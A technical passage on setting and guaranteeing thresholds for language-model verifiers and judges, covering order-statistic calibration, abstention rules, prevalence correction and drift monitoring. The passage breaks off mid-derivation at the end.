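Tian and colleagues combined judges without fitting a calibration map. They gave one model, the "fuser", every judge's choice, confidence and explanation, and asked it for a final verdict and a confidence. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy on JudgeBench was 86.3% and the ECE was 6.4 points, compared with 80.0% and 10.8 points for a majority vote of the judges. The choice of fuser mattered more than the method. With GPT-4o as the fuser, accuracy was only 49.7% and the ECE was 44.1 points.

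## Setting the threshold on labelled examples

A developer who only needs to accept or reject solutions can skip the probabilities and set the threshold directly from solutions with trusted labels. The work goes in this order:

1. Collect and label solutions from the stream that the verifier will check.
2. Split them by problem into three sets: one for choosing the verifier and its prompt, a calibration set for the threshold, and a test set.
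3. Fix the limit on the error that matters most, and the acceptable risk of exceeding it, before looking at any scores.
4. Choose the threshold on the calibration set.
5. Run the test set once.

The first step can take the most work. Setting a threshold to limit false rejections requires labelled valid solutions, and if 5% of the stream is valid, finding 100 of them means labelling about 2,000 candidates. Labelling only the candidates the verifier accepts would take less work, but that sample would contain no false rejections. Limiting false acceptances requires invalid solutions instead, and about 105 labelled candidates from the same stream would include 100.

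The sets have to stay separate because every choice made using a set of labels favours options that did well on those labels by luck. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) advises choosing the judge on separate data from that used to measure its error rates. A developer who rewrites the prompt after a bad test result has turned the test set into tuning data and needs a new test set.

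### Why the sample's own 5% point fails

A threshold that rejects 5% of the valid solutions in the calibration set is the obvious choice for a 5% limit on false rejections, but its true error rate can exceed that limit. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested this approach by simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They drew 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each from two overlapping bell curves and set a threshold on each data set. Because they knew the curves, they could calculate each threshold's true error rate. Only about half of the thresholds were within the 5% limit, and cross-validation did no better.

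Suppose we sort 100 valid solutions by score and put the threshold at the sixth-lowest score, so that five are rejected. There is a 62% chance that the true false rejection rate is over 5%. This happens when five or fewer of the 100 come from the lowest-scoring 5% of all the valid solutions the verifier could be given, because the sixth-lowest score then lies above that group.

### The order-statistic rule

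Tong and colleagues' remedy is to reject fewer calibration solutions than the limit suggests. They use the binomial distribution to calculate how many fewer. Nie, Hou and colleagues (2025) use the same rule in *FactTest* to limit how often a system treats a language model's false answers as true, so their calibration examples are wrong answers. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* applies the rule to valid solutions to limit false rejections.

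Let n be the number of valid calibration solutions, τ the limit on false rejections, and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding that limit. The rule works with a rejection score, such as the number of votes against a solution, and sorts the n scores from lowest to highest. For each rank k, the chance of exceeding the limit is at most

v(k) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × (1 − τ)^j × τ^(n − j)

The developer takes the smallest k for which v(k) is no more than δ and rejects only solutions that score strictly above the kth. At most n − k of the calibration solutions can then be rejected. With n = 100 and τ = 5%, the figures are:

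| k | Most calibration solutions rejected | Chance of exceeding the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.6% |
| 99 | 1 | 3.7% |
| 98 | 2 | 11.8% |
| 97 | 3 | 25.8% |
| 95 | 5 | 61.6% |

Setting δ = 0.10 gives k = 99, which allows one false rejection in the calibration set instead of five. The result holds for any distribution of scores and any sample size, provided the solutions are independent draws from the stream, so ten solutions to one problem don't count as ten draws.

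When several verifiers or prompts are tried on the same calibration set, they must share the allowance δ. Feng and colleagues suggest a standard correction, which divides δ by the number of attempts. With five prompts, δ falls from 0.10 to 0.02, and the threshold can no longer reject even one of 100 valid solutions.

The caution has a price. At k = 99, the true false rejection rate averages about 2%, so the verifier is more lenient than the limit requires and passes more invalid solutions. A larger calibration set narrows the gap:

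| Valid calibration solutions | Most that can be rejected (5% limit, δ = 0.10) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 200 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 500 | 18 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% |

Some methods give a weaker guarantee and allow a stricter threshold. Conformal prediction, a family of methods for attaching guarantees to a model's outputs, usually keeps the error within its limit on average over many possible calibration sets. With 100 valid solutions, an average guarantee would allow four to be rejected, but the resulting threshold would exceed the 5% limit 44% of the time. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) split its data in half 1,000 times, setting the threshold on one half and measuring on the other. The share of factual outputs matched its target on average but varied between splits, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. An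 average guarantee may suit a team that recalibrates every week, but the order-statistic rule is better for someone who keeps one threshold for a year, because they rely on a single calibration set.

### The smallest useful calibration set

As with a small test set, a verifier can reject none of the calibration solutions by luck even if its true false rejection rate is at the limit. A guarantee requires that chance to be no more than δ:

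(1 − τ)^n ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − τ)

With δ = 0.10, a 10% limit on false rejection requires at least 22 labelled valid solutions, a 5% limit requires 45, and a 1% limit requires 230. With only 44 valid solutions and a 5% limit, no rank qualifies, so the only safe choice is to accept everything. If 5% of the solutions in a stream are valid, finding 230 valid ones would require labelling about 4,600 candidates.

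When the number of labelled examples is near the minimum, a single wrong label can decide the threshold. If one of 45 supposedly valid solutions has a fatal flaw and the verifier gives it the lowest possible score, the threshold drops to that score and the verifier can't reject anything. Hard2Verify's mislabelled solutions show that this is a realistic worry, so developers should recheck every valid label before running the verifier.

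### The held-out Putnam test

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* used this rule to set its held-out Putnam thresholds. With 100 valid calibration solutions, a 5% limit and δ = 0.10, the threshold was the 99th-lowest rejection score.

For whole-solution voting, that score was 16 rejections out of 16, which no solution can exceed, so voting rejected nothing. For OSVerify, it was 15 out of 16, so OSVerify could reject any solution with a proposed error that was voted substantial all 16 times. This rule caught 45 of the 58 invalid solutions.

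Voting failed because at least two valid solutions tied at the maximum score, the strict end of its scale, and with 100 examples the rule can disregard only one badly misjudged valid solution. Taking more votes wouldn't separate solutions that the model always rejects.

A developer could break such ties at random. With a 10% limit, the rule let voting reject solutions with 15 or more rejections, so at most five calibration solutions had that many. Between two and five were therefore tied at 16, and random tie-breaking would have let voting reject between a third and two thirds of the test solutions with 16 rejections. Only about 20% of the invalid solutions get that many, so this would catch roughly 7% to 13% of invalid solutions, far below OSVerify's 78%. It would also reject some valid proofs at random.

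Sample size may have contributed too. Suppose a verifier gives its worst score to 2% of all valid solutions, well within a 5% limit on false rejections. If the calibration set has 100 valid solutions and only one may be rejected, there is a 40% chance that no more than one has the worst score, so most calibration sets would leave the verifier unable to reject anything. With 500 valid solutions and 18 allowed rejections, the verifier could almost always reject solutions with the worst score. Counting the valid solutions that share the worst score is a quick first check on whether to collect more labels or look for a finer score.

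OSVerify wrongly rejected two of the 50 valid test solutions, but 50 solutions are too few to confirm the 5% limit. The assurance that the limit holds comes from the calibration set. The test can still reveal a gross failure, such as a bug or a calibration set that doesn't resemble the test material.

### When the threshold stops holding

All of this assumes that future solutions resemble the calibration set. Hu, Zhang and colleagues note in *CoFact* that real applications often violate this assumption, and propose a conformal method for data that shifts over time.

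A change in the base rate alone does no harm to a limit on false rejections, but other changes can:

How well a judge tells correct answers from incorrect ones can depend on which model generated them. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. J, the true positive rate minus the false acceptance rate, was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's, barely better than guessing.

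When a verifier is replaced, the old threshold may not suit the new model, even if accuracy is unchanged. A newer or larger model is also not necessarily a better judge. Yang and colleagues found no significant gain in any of nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases. On one set of response pairs, Qwen3's accuracy was 77.9% with 1.7 billion parameters and 76.9% with 32 billion.

Verifiers reject a far larger share of correct solutions to hard problems than to easy ones. Suppose a threshold falsely rejects 2% of correct solutions to easy problems and 15% of those to hard problems. If hard problems account for a fifth of the correct solutions in the calibration set, the overall false rejection rate is 4.6%, which is within a 5% limit. If they later account for three fifths, the rate rises to 9.8%, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

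If the verifier, prompt or vote count changes, the developer can keep the old labels and only has to rerun the new setup on them and choose the threshold again. If the generator or the kind of problem changes, the developer needs new labels. Maps that correct the scores themselves have the same problem when they are applied to a new domain.

### What to monitor

Rerunning the verifier on old labelled solutions can reveal changes in the verifier's model but not in the incoming solutions. To detect changes in the solutions, the developer can track the acceptance rate and the spread of scores separately for each generator and type of problem. If a verifier normally accepts 40% of 1,000 solutions a week, chance moves the acceptance rate by about 1.5 points in a typical week, so a jump of 5 points needs an explanation.

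Yang and colleagues also recommend logging the raw outputs, the share that the software could parse, and what happened to the rest. In their own experiment, accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points when two judges debated, but the software had counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for the first response without recording how often this happened. They therefore couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate. A verifier that treats unreadable output as a rejection has the same weakness, since a formatting change can raise its false rejection rate.

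Checking a random sample of rejected solutions is an inefficient way to find false rejections when valid solutions are rare. With a 5% base rate, a 5% false rejection rate and a 70% true negative rate, only one rejected solution in 267 is valid. Running the verifier on new solutions already known to be valid is much faster. If it rejects four out of 20, its false rejection rate is almost certainly above the 5% limit, because a true rate of 5% would produce four or more rejections only 1.6% of the time. Confirming that a threshold meets the limit takes more labels than detecting that it doesn't.

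### Estimating the valid share from the acceptance rate

A change in the acceptance rate can come from a change in the solutions or in the verifier. If 5% of solutions are valid, a verifier with a 95% true positive rate and a 70% true negative rate accepts 33% of all solutions. If that rises to 38%, the valid share may have increased from 5% to 12%, or the true negative rate may have fallen from 70% to 65%.

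If the error rates really are constant and known, the acceptance rate a does reveal the valid share b. Accepted solutions are a mix of valid and invalid ones:

a = b × TPR + (1 − b) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for b gives

b = (a + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 70% accepts 50% of answers, only a third of all the answers are correct.

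The denominator is J, so minor errors in the measured rates have large effects when J is small. The table compares a lenient verifier like those in the student-code study (TPR 96%, TNR 25%) with an accurate one (TPR and TNR both 90%). Half the solutions are valid in each case, so the lenient verifier accepts 85.5% of all solutions and the accurate one accepts 50%.

| Error in the measured TNR | Estimated valid share, lenient verifier | Estimated valid share, accurate verifier |
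|---|---|---|
| 5 points too low | 34% | 47% |
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 5 points too high | 60% | 53% |

With 100 labelled invalid solutions, the estimate of the lenient verifier's true negative rate has a standard error of more than 4 points, so errors of 5 points are normal.

### Confidence intervals and their critics

Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates as well as in the acceptance rate. Ignoring small-sample adjustments, the standard error of b is

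√[ a(1 − a)/n + (1 − b)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + b² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / J

where n is now the number of unlabelled solutions the verifier has judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled invalid and valid ones. In simulations with 200 labels, the 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. An interval built from the raw acceptance rate almost never did.

Correct intervals can still be too wide to use. With 100 labels of each kind and unlimited verdicts, the formula gives about ±5 points for the accurate verifier in the table and ±22 for the lenient one. Labelling 200 randomly chosen solutions without using a verifier gives ±7. The lenient verifier would need about 2,000 labels to match that, so for this purpose it is worse than no verifier.

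Lee and colleagues calculate that if the verifier's true positive and true negative rates are equal, both must be above about 85% before the correction can beat using the same labels directly. The requirement is higher when the valid share is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, met the condition, though the strongest came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of model responses.

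The correction still works when the base rate changes, so a developer could label one calibration set and reuse it. Fiedler's main objection is to reusing the same set across generators. The table gives Fiedler's estimates of how much more accurate Gemma 3 was than Qwen 2.5 on the biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Difference, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
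| Raw acceptance rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, one shared calibration set | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate calibration sets | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration sets | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared calibration made a wrong result worse, and the result still looked certain. When two generators share the same error rates, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J, so with Qwen's J of 0.382, a difference of −12.7 becomes about −33. Shared calibration can therefore enlarge a misleading difference but never reverse it.

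PPI++ starts from the hand-labelled accuracy of the generator being measured and adjusts it by the gap between the verifier's acceptance rates on labelled and unlabelled answers. It gives this adjustment little weight when the verifier is poor, so a bad verifier harms the estimate less. Its interval here still did not contain the true difference.

Lee and colleagues' correction assumes that the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler shows that this assumption can fail badly between two ordinary models. Lee and colleagues, in turn, show that methods like PPI++ become biased when the share of valid answers differs between the labelled set and the new material. Their correction therefore suits a stream with one generator and a changing share of valid answers, while PPI++ suits comparisons between generators with fresh labels for each. Fiedler recommends reporting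 J for every generator, with a confidence interval, and making weaker claims when J is low.

### Testing against a fixed limit

Sometimes the question is only whether the share of invalid outputs is below some limit α. Feng and colleagues turn this into a hypothesis test. At the limit, the verifier should reject a share of

FRR + (TNR − FRR) × α

of the outputs, where FRR is its false rejection rate. The system passes if the observed share is lower by a margin that covers the uncertainty in both error rates.

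Suppose a system's failure rate must be below 25%, and the verifier rejects 90% of invalid outputs and 10% of valid ones. If the failure rate were exactly 25%, the verifier would reject 30% of outputs. With 10,000 verdicts, 100 human labels (25 of them on invalid outputs) and a 5% risk of passing a bad system, the margin is 5 points, so the system passes only if the verifier rejects fewer than 25% of its outputs. That corresponds to a true failure rate of about 19%. If the verifier's error rates were known exactly, a failure rate of 24% would be low enough to pass. Feng and colleagues call the difference between these two failure rates the oracle gap. Testing on the 100 human labels alone would require an observed failure rate of about 18%, so 10,000 verdicts from a fairly good verifier add very little.

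Their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe responses are consistent with this. The test performed better than using human labels alone when the judge was good, and methods related to PPI++ usually performed even better, especially with poor judges. Feng and colleagues prefer their test because it shows how the judge's two error rates affect the result. Unlike the order-statistic rule, the test has only an approximate guarantee, because it relies on a normal approximation that they warn may be imprecise when the calibration set is extremely small or failures are rare.

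## Letting the verifier abstain

A verifier with a single threshold has to accept or reject every solution, including those it can barely judge. With two thresholds, it can accept solutions that score above the upper one, reject those that score below the lower one, and refer the rest to a person or a stronger check. This can reduce false acceptances and false rejections at the same time, which moving a single threshold can't do, but checking the referred solutions takes additional time or compute.

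### Two thresholds from three costs

Chow's rule, which dates from 1970, adds the cost of referring a solution, C_R, to the costs of a false acceptance, C_FA, and a false rejection, C_FR. If the solution has probability p of being valid, comparing C_R with the average costs of accepting and rejecting gives this rule:

- accept if p ≥ 1 − C_R / C_FA
- reject if p ≤ C_R / C_FR
- refer otherwise

Suppose a false acceptance has a loss of 9, a false rejection a loss of 1 and a referral a loss of 0.5. The upper threshold is then 1 − 0.5/9, or about 0.944, and the lower one is 0.5.

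| Probability of validity | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of referring | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.50 | accept |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.50 | refer |
| 0.70 | 2.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | refer |
| 0.30 | 6.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | reject |

Without referrals, the threshold would be 0.9, so most of the referral range covers solutions that the verifier would otherwise have rejected. If a referral carries a loss of 0.9 or more, it is never worth using, because the better of accepting and rejecting always has an expected loss of 0.9 or less.

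When either error has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of c, the thresholds for accepting and rejecting are 1 − c and c, respectively. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of each threshold the probability falls.

These formulas assume that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer misjudges 5% of valid solutions and 5% of invalid ones, the range for referral in the example narrows to 0.68–0.94.

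Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites evidence that the rule performs poorly when the probabilities are far off. It needs a cost function too, and *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) warns that working one out for every problem may not be feasible.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) treats the two thresholds as two points on the ROC curve, which a developer can do without error costs or calibrated probabilities. The upper threshold determines the false acceptance rate, and the lower one determines the false rejection rate. On Yue and Vance's trivia answers, accepting at 0.974 or above and rejecting below 0.500 would give 2% false acceptance and 10% false rejection, compared with 6% and 25% for a single threshold of 0.881.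 But the verifier would refer about 35% of the answers. At the costs used above, the total would be about 30 units per 100 answers, compared with 35 for the single threshold.

### Coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of cases on which the verifier gives a verdict, and selective risk is the error rate among those verdicts. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the tradeoff between them with a risk-coverage curve, which plots one against the other as the confidence cutoff changes. The results for the judge in *JEV-as-a-Judge* give two points on such a curve. The judge was wrong on about 11% of all items, but on only 5% of those where its confidence was at least 0.9, which made up 77% of the total.

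A user can limit risk and maximise coverage, or fix coverage and minimise risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls these the bounded-improvement and bounded-abstention models. Limiting risk suits someone who has a quality standard to meet, and fixing coverage suits a team that can review only a certain number of cases a day.

A cutoff on confidence is a special case of using two thresholds. Requiring 90% confidence in either verdict means accepting when the probability of validity is at least 0.9 and rejecting when it is at most 0.1. These thresholds are symmetric, so the rule treats false acceptance and false rejection as equally bad. The judging methods below all use a cutoff of this kind.

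### A guarantee on the error rate

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, gave an early method for guaranteeing the error rate of a language-model judge that can abstain. Their judges pick the better of two responses, and an error is a disagreement with the human choice. The method sets the cutoff as follows:

1. Run the judge on labelled examples and record each verdict and its confidence.
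2. Start with a very strict cutoff, and count the verdicts that pass it and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the highest rate at which so few errors would still have a probability of at least δ, the accepted risk of a wrong guarantee.
4. If the bound is within the limit, loosen the cutoff and repeat. Stop when the bound exceeds the limit, and keep the last cutoff that passed.

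This is a Clopper-Pearson bound. With a 10% limit and δ = 0.05, a set of 200 verdicts passes only if it contains at most 12 errors, or 6%. A set of fewer than 29 verdicts can't pass even if all of them are right.

Jung and colleagues applied this to a cascade where Mistral-7B judges first and passes uncertain cases to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4. To measure confidence, they prompted each model several times with examples of different people's preferences and averaged its answers. On pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement and δ = 0.10, the cascade covered 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When they chose GPT-4's cutoff by its observed error rate, with no margin, GPT-4 covered 57.7% of cases but met the target in only 47.5% of splits.

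The cases on which the cascade abstained were also harder for people. On a sample of chatbot conversations, an average of 81.5% of annotators agreed with the majority on those cases, compared with 90.2% on the cases the cascade judged.

### A second look with search results

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies the same bound to a judge that decides whether a single answer is correct. The judge first answers "True" or "False" from memory. Its uncertainty is measured by the entropy of the two probabilities, which is highest when they are equal. If the uncertainty is above a first cutoff, the system searches the web with the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again. If the new verdict's uncertainty is above a second cutoff, the judge abstains.

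The experimenters used labelled answers to choose the pair of cutoffs that gave the most verdicts while keeping the Clopper-Pearson bound within the limit. They used 2,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, half for calibration and half for testing, with δ = 0.05. The table shows averages over 100 splits, with Qwen3-8B as both the answering model and the judge.

| Error limit | TriviaQA error | TriviaQA coverage | HotpotQA error | HotpotQA coverage |
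|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 8% | 63% | 5% | 4% |
| 15% | 14% | 91% | 13% | 49% |
| 20% | 16% | 100% | 18% | 74% |

The average error stayed within the limit throughout. But on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the judge hardly ever gave a verdict when the limit was 10% or lower.

The second look greatly increased coverage, but the search results explain only part of the increase. On HotpotQA at the 20% limit, coverage was 5% with the judge's memory alone and 74% with search results. The second prompt without any results filled in gave 57%, so most of the gain came from something other than the retrieved text. The evidence mattered more on TriviaQA, where coverage at the 10% limit was 28% from memory, 38% with the second prompt but no results, and 63% with search results.

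The Clopper-Pearson guarantee holds for a pair of cutoffs chosen in advance, but the experimenters searched many pairs and kept the best. Correcting for the search reduced coverage at the 20% error limit from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions. They argue that this correction is far too cautious because neighbouring cutoffs select almost the same cases, so their main results use the uncorrected version. An average error within the limit is reassuring, but it doesn't show that 95% of calibrations would meet the limit.

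The guarantee also depends on how the labels define a correct answer. The main experiments used another language model to compare each answer with a reference. When exact text matching was used instead, a Qwen3-14B judge's coverage on Natural Questions at the 15% limit fell from 56% to zero, because the matching labeled many correct answers as wrong.

### Judging in both orders

A judge comparing two responses may favour whichever comes first. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) presents each pair in both orders and averages the probabilities that the judge gives to the same response. If a judge gives response A a 95% chance of being better when A comes first but 5% when it comes second, the average is 50%. This is maximum uncertainty, so the judge abstains even though it looked confident both times.

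SCOPE sets the cutoff with a simpler rule than Clopper-Pearson. For an error limit α, it picks the loosest cutoff that satisfies

errors + 1 ≤ α × verdicts given

The extra 1 allows for the next case being wrong. With a 10% limit, 200 calibration verdicts can contain up to 19 errors, compared with 12 under the Clopper-Pearson rule with δ = 0.05. Allowing more errors increases coverage, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average, as is usual for conformal methods.

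The table shows results with a 10% limit, averaged over 1,000 splits of 2,000 pairs from each benchmark.

| Judge and benchmark | Error without abstention | Error with SCOPE | Coverage with SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Bench | 26.9% | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RewardBench | 24.3% | 9.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Chatbot Arena | 24.9% | 9.9% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MT-Bench | 24.5% | 9.8% | 54.3% |
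| Llama-3.1-70B, RewardBench | 13.4% | 9.9% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Chatbot Arena | 19.8% | 9.9% | 58.3% |

Tightening the limit to 5% cut coverage on MT-Bench to 1.8% for Qwen and 7.2% for Llama.

With the Qwen judge, SCOPE covered 24.6% of MT-Bench pairs, while a cutoff chosen on observed error alone covered 10.2%. The gain must come from SCOPE's two-order score, because the cutoff used ordinary one-order probabilities and the extra margin in SCOPE's rule can only reduce coverage.

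A judge whose error rate is above the limit must abstain on some cases. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives a lower bound on the abstention rate, and simple counting also gives one. To meet a 10% limit, a judge that is wrong 26% of the time must abstain on at least 18% of cases, (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.90, even if it abstains only on its errors. The Qwen judge abstained on 75% of MT-Bench pairs, so most of its abstentions came from imperfect ranking.

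SCOPE needs token probabilities, and swapping the order of responses has no direct equivalent for a verifier that reads one solution. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) handles longer lists of responses. It produces a shortlist likely to contain the best response, then names a single winner only if it can certify the choice.

### Abstaining after many samples

In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) let the whole system decline to answer. A solver writes 16 solutions to a mathematics problem, and a trained model called the Mirror-Verifier writes 16 critiques of each. A solution's score is the share of critiques that call it correct. The system picks an answer by a vote weighted by these scores, but gives it only if the scores of the solutions that reached it average at least 0.20.

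Their honesty score gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, then averages over all problems and multiplies by 100.

| System | 2024 AIME | Minerva | All five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B solver, majority vote | −60.0 | −29.0 | 11.4 |
| 1.5B solver, Mirror-Verifier | −13.3 | −5.2 | 32.7 |
| 7B solver, majority vote | −53.4 | −19.2 | 23.6 |
| 7B solver, Mirror-Verifier | −26.7 | −14.3 | 31.3 |

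Abstention helped a lot, but scores on the 2024 AIME and on Minerva, a set of science problems, were still negative, so the system would have done better on these sets by never answering. Under this scoring, an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and fewer than half of the answers given on these sets were right. The 0.20 cutoff was therefore too low for hard problems. The experimenters used it for every method and benchmark without calibrating it, so it carries no guarantee.

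The comparison also favours the Mirror-Verifier because majority voting had no option to abstain, although one could have been added for cases where the winning answer had few votes.

### Low overall error, high false acceptance

Limiting the overall error rate doesn't limit the false acceptance rate. Suppose a verifier judges 1,000 solutions, 950 of them valid. It accepts all the valid ones and 40 of the 50 invalid ones, so its false acceptance rate is 80% even though its overall error rate is only 4%.

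| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Errors among all verdicts | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Errors among acceptances | 40 of 990 (4%) |
| Errors among rejections | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| False rejection rate | 0 of 950 (0%) |
| False acceptance rate | 40 of 50 (80%) |

If these were calibration results, the Clopper-Pearson bound with δ = 0.05 would be about 5.2%, so the verifier would meet a 6% limit without abstaining. Most validators in the student-code study also combined high accuracy with high false acceptance. When valid solutions are rare, a verifier can meet the same limit while rejecting nearly all of them.

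This could also explain why an empty search prompt raised coverage on HotpotQA. If most of the answers were wrong and the prompt made the judge reject more often, the judge's overall error would fall even if it became no better at recognising correct answers. We can't tell from the overall error rate whether this happened.

Setting a precision target for each type of verdict doesn't solve the problem either. MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a software tutorial with simulated scores, looks for two thresholds that make at least 80% of "hallucinated" verdicts and 85% of "not hallucinated" verdicts correct while abstaining on at most 20% of cases. The chosen thresholds met all three targets on test data, with an abstention rate of 8.1%. But the verifier in the table would meet such precision targets too, because only 40 of its 990 acceptances are false.

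The remedy is to limit the errors separately among valid and invalid solutions. A developer can do this by applying the single-threshold order-statistic rule twice. The developer uses labelled invalid solutions to set the upper threshold, which limits false acceptance, and labelled valid ones to set the lower threshold, which limits false rejection. The verifier refers any solution that scores between them. If the lower threshold is above the upper one, any single threshold between them meets both limits, and the verifier doesn't need to refer anything.

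*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) gives a more elaborate method that tests many pairs of thresholds against both error limits at once. Its guarantee still holds if the base rate changes, as long as the valid and invalid solutions stay similar. On data for predicting whether defendants reoffend, allowing abstention typically kept both error rates below 25%, while a method without it kept one below 25% but left the other well above.

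Their error rates count only the cases that get a verdict. If a verifier refers 45 of 50 invalid solutions to reviewers and accepts four of the other five, its false acceptance rate is 80% among the invalid solutions it decides but 8% among all invalid solutions. The 8% matters more to a user whose reviewers catch those it refers, while the 80% shows that the verifier's verdicts on invalid solutions are unreliable. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, count errors among all cases in each class, as the order-statistic approach does.

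Setting separate limits on false acceptance and false rejection takes many more labels than limiting the overall error rate. Any 59 error-free verdicts are enough to certify a 5% overall limit with 95% confidence, but the same limit on false acceptance needs 59 invalid solutions that all score below the upper threshold. If 5% of solutions are invalid, finding 59 means labelling about 1,180 solutions. Allowing four false acceptances raises the requirement to 181 invalid solutions, or about 3,620 labels. In Kalan and colleagues' analysis, the margin of error for each class shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels in that class, so extra valid solutions can't make up for a shortage of invalid ones.

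Separate limits can also lead to far more referrals. Suppose the scores of the 40 accepted invalid solutions in the example are spread evenly among those of the valid ones. To reduce false acceptances to two, the upper threshold has to exclude 95% of these invalid solutions, and it will also exclude about 95% of the valid ones. The verifier would then refer about 940 of the 1,000 solutions. Only a score that ranks solutions better would reduce that number.

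### Confident mistakes

A verifier that refers only uncertain cases never refers its confident mistakes. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, a Qwen3-14B judge accepted the claim that Steve Carell voiced a character in SpongeBob SquarePants and called it "a well-documented fact". It changed its verdict after reading search results that named Johnny Depp instead. But the system searches only when the judge's uncertainty is above the first cutoff, so an error made with enough confidence would go unchecked.

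Using several models doesn't remove the problem. When all nine judges in Kohli's panel agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. A system that referred only disagreements would miss all those errors.

Reviewing the referred cases can't reveal these mistakes either, so a developer also has to check a random sample of the verdicts the verifier gave on its own. In the example with 1,000 solutions, the verifier referred nothing, but checking 100 random acceptances would find about four of its 40 false acceptances.

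## Thresholds when the verifier picks from many samples

A verifier that accepts 2% of wrong solutions may be strict enough for checking a single solution but too lenient for a system that keeps sampling until something passes. If the generator always gets a problem wrong, the chance that a wrong solution has passed is 18% after ten samples and 64% after 50, because each sample is another chance to pass. A false rejection usually just means drawing another sample, unless the verifier rejects every correct solution to that problem.

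### Rejection sampling and best-of-N

Suppose a generator writes four solutions to one problem, in this order:

| Sample | Score | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.75 | correct |
| 3 | 0.95 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.85 | correct |

Rejection sampling returns the first solution whose score reaches the threshold, while best-of-N generates N solutions and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose a verifier scores the first of four solutions below 0.7, the second, which is correct, between 0.7 and 0.9, and the third, which is wrong, above 0.9 and highest of the four. With a threshold of 0.7, rejection sampling stops at the second solution and returns it, but with a threshold of 0.9 it returns the third. Best-of-two returns the second solution, but best-of-four returns the third.

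Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out how the ROC curve determines the accuracy of both methods. Let π be the generator's chance of solving a particular problem in one attempt, and let T and F be the verifier's true positive rate and false acceptance rate on solutions to that problem. For rejection sampling,

accuracy = Tπ / (Tπ + F(1 − π))

average number of samples = 1 / (Tπ + F(1 − π))

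The first formula is the usual one for precision, with π as the base rate. The second holds because a sample passes with probability Tπ + F(1 − π), and an event with probability s takes 1/s attempts on average.

The table applies the formulas to a problem with π = 0.2, using the error rates that Yue and Vance measured on trivia answers.

| Threshold | T | F | Accuracy | Average samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
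| 0.500 | 90% | 33% | 41% | 2.3 |
| 0.881 | 75% | 6% | 76% | 5.1 |
| 0.974 | 53% | 2% | 87% | 8.2 |

The strictest threshold rejects nearly half of the correct solutions but gives the highest accuracy, at the price of more samples.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Raising the threshold further doesn't always bring accuracy close to 100%. At very strict thresholds, T and F both approach zero, and what matters is how fast each one shrinks. If the ROC curve starts at zero with slope m, T is approximately mF near that point. Substituting this into the accuracy formula gives

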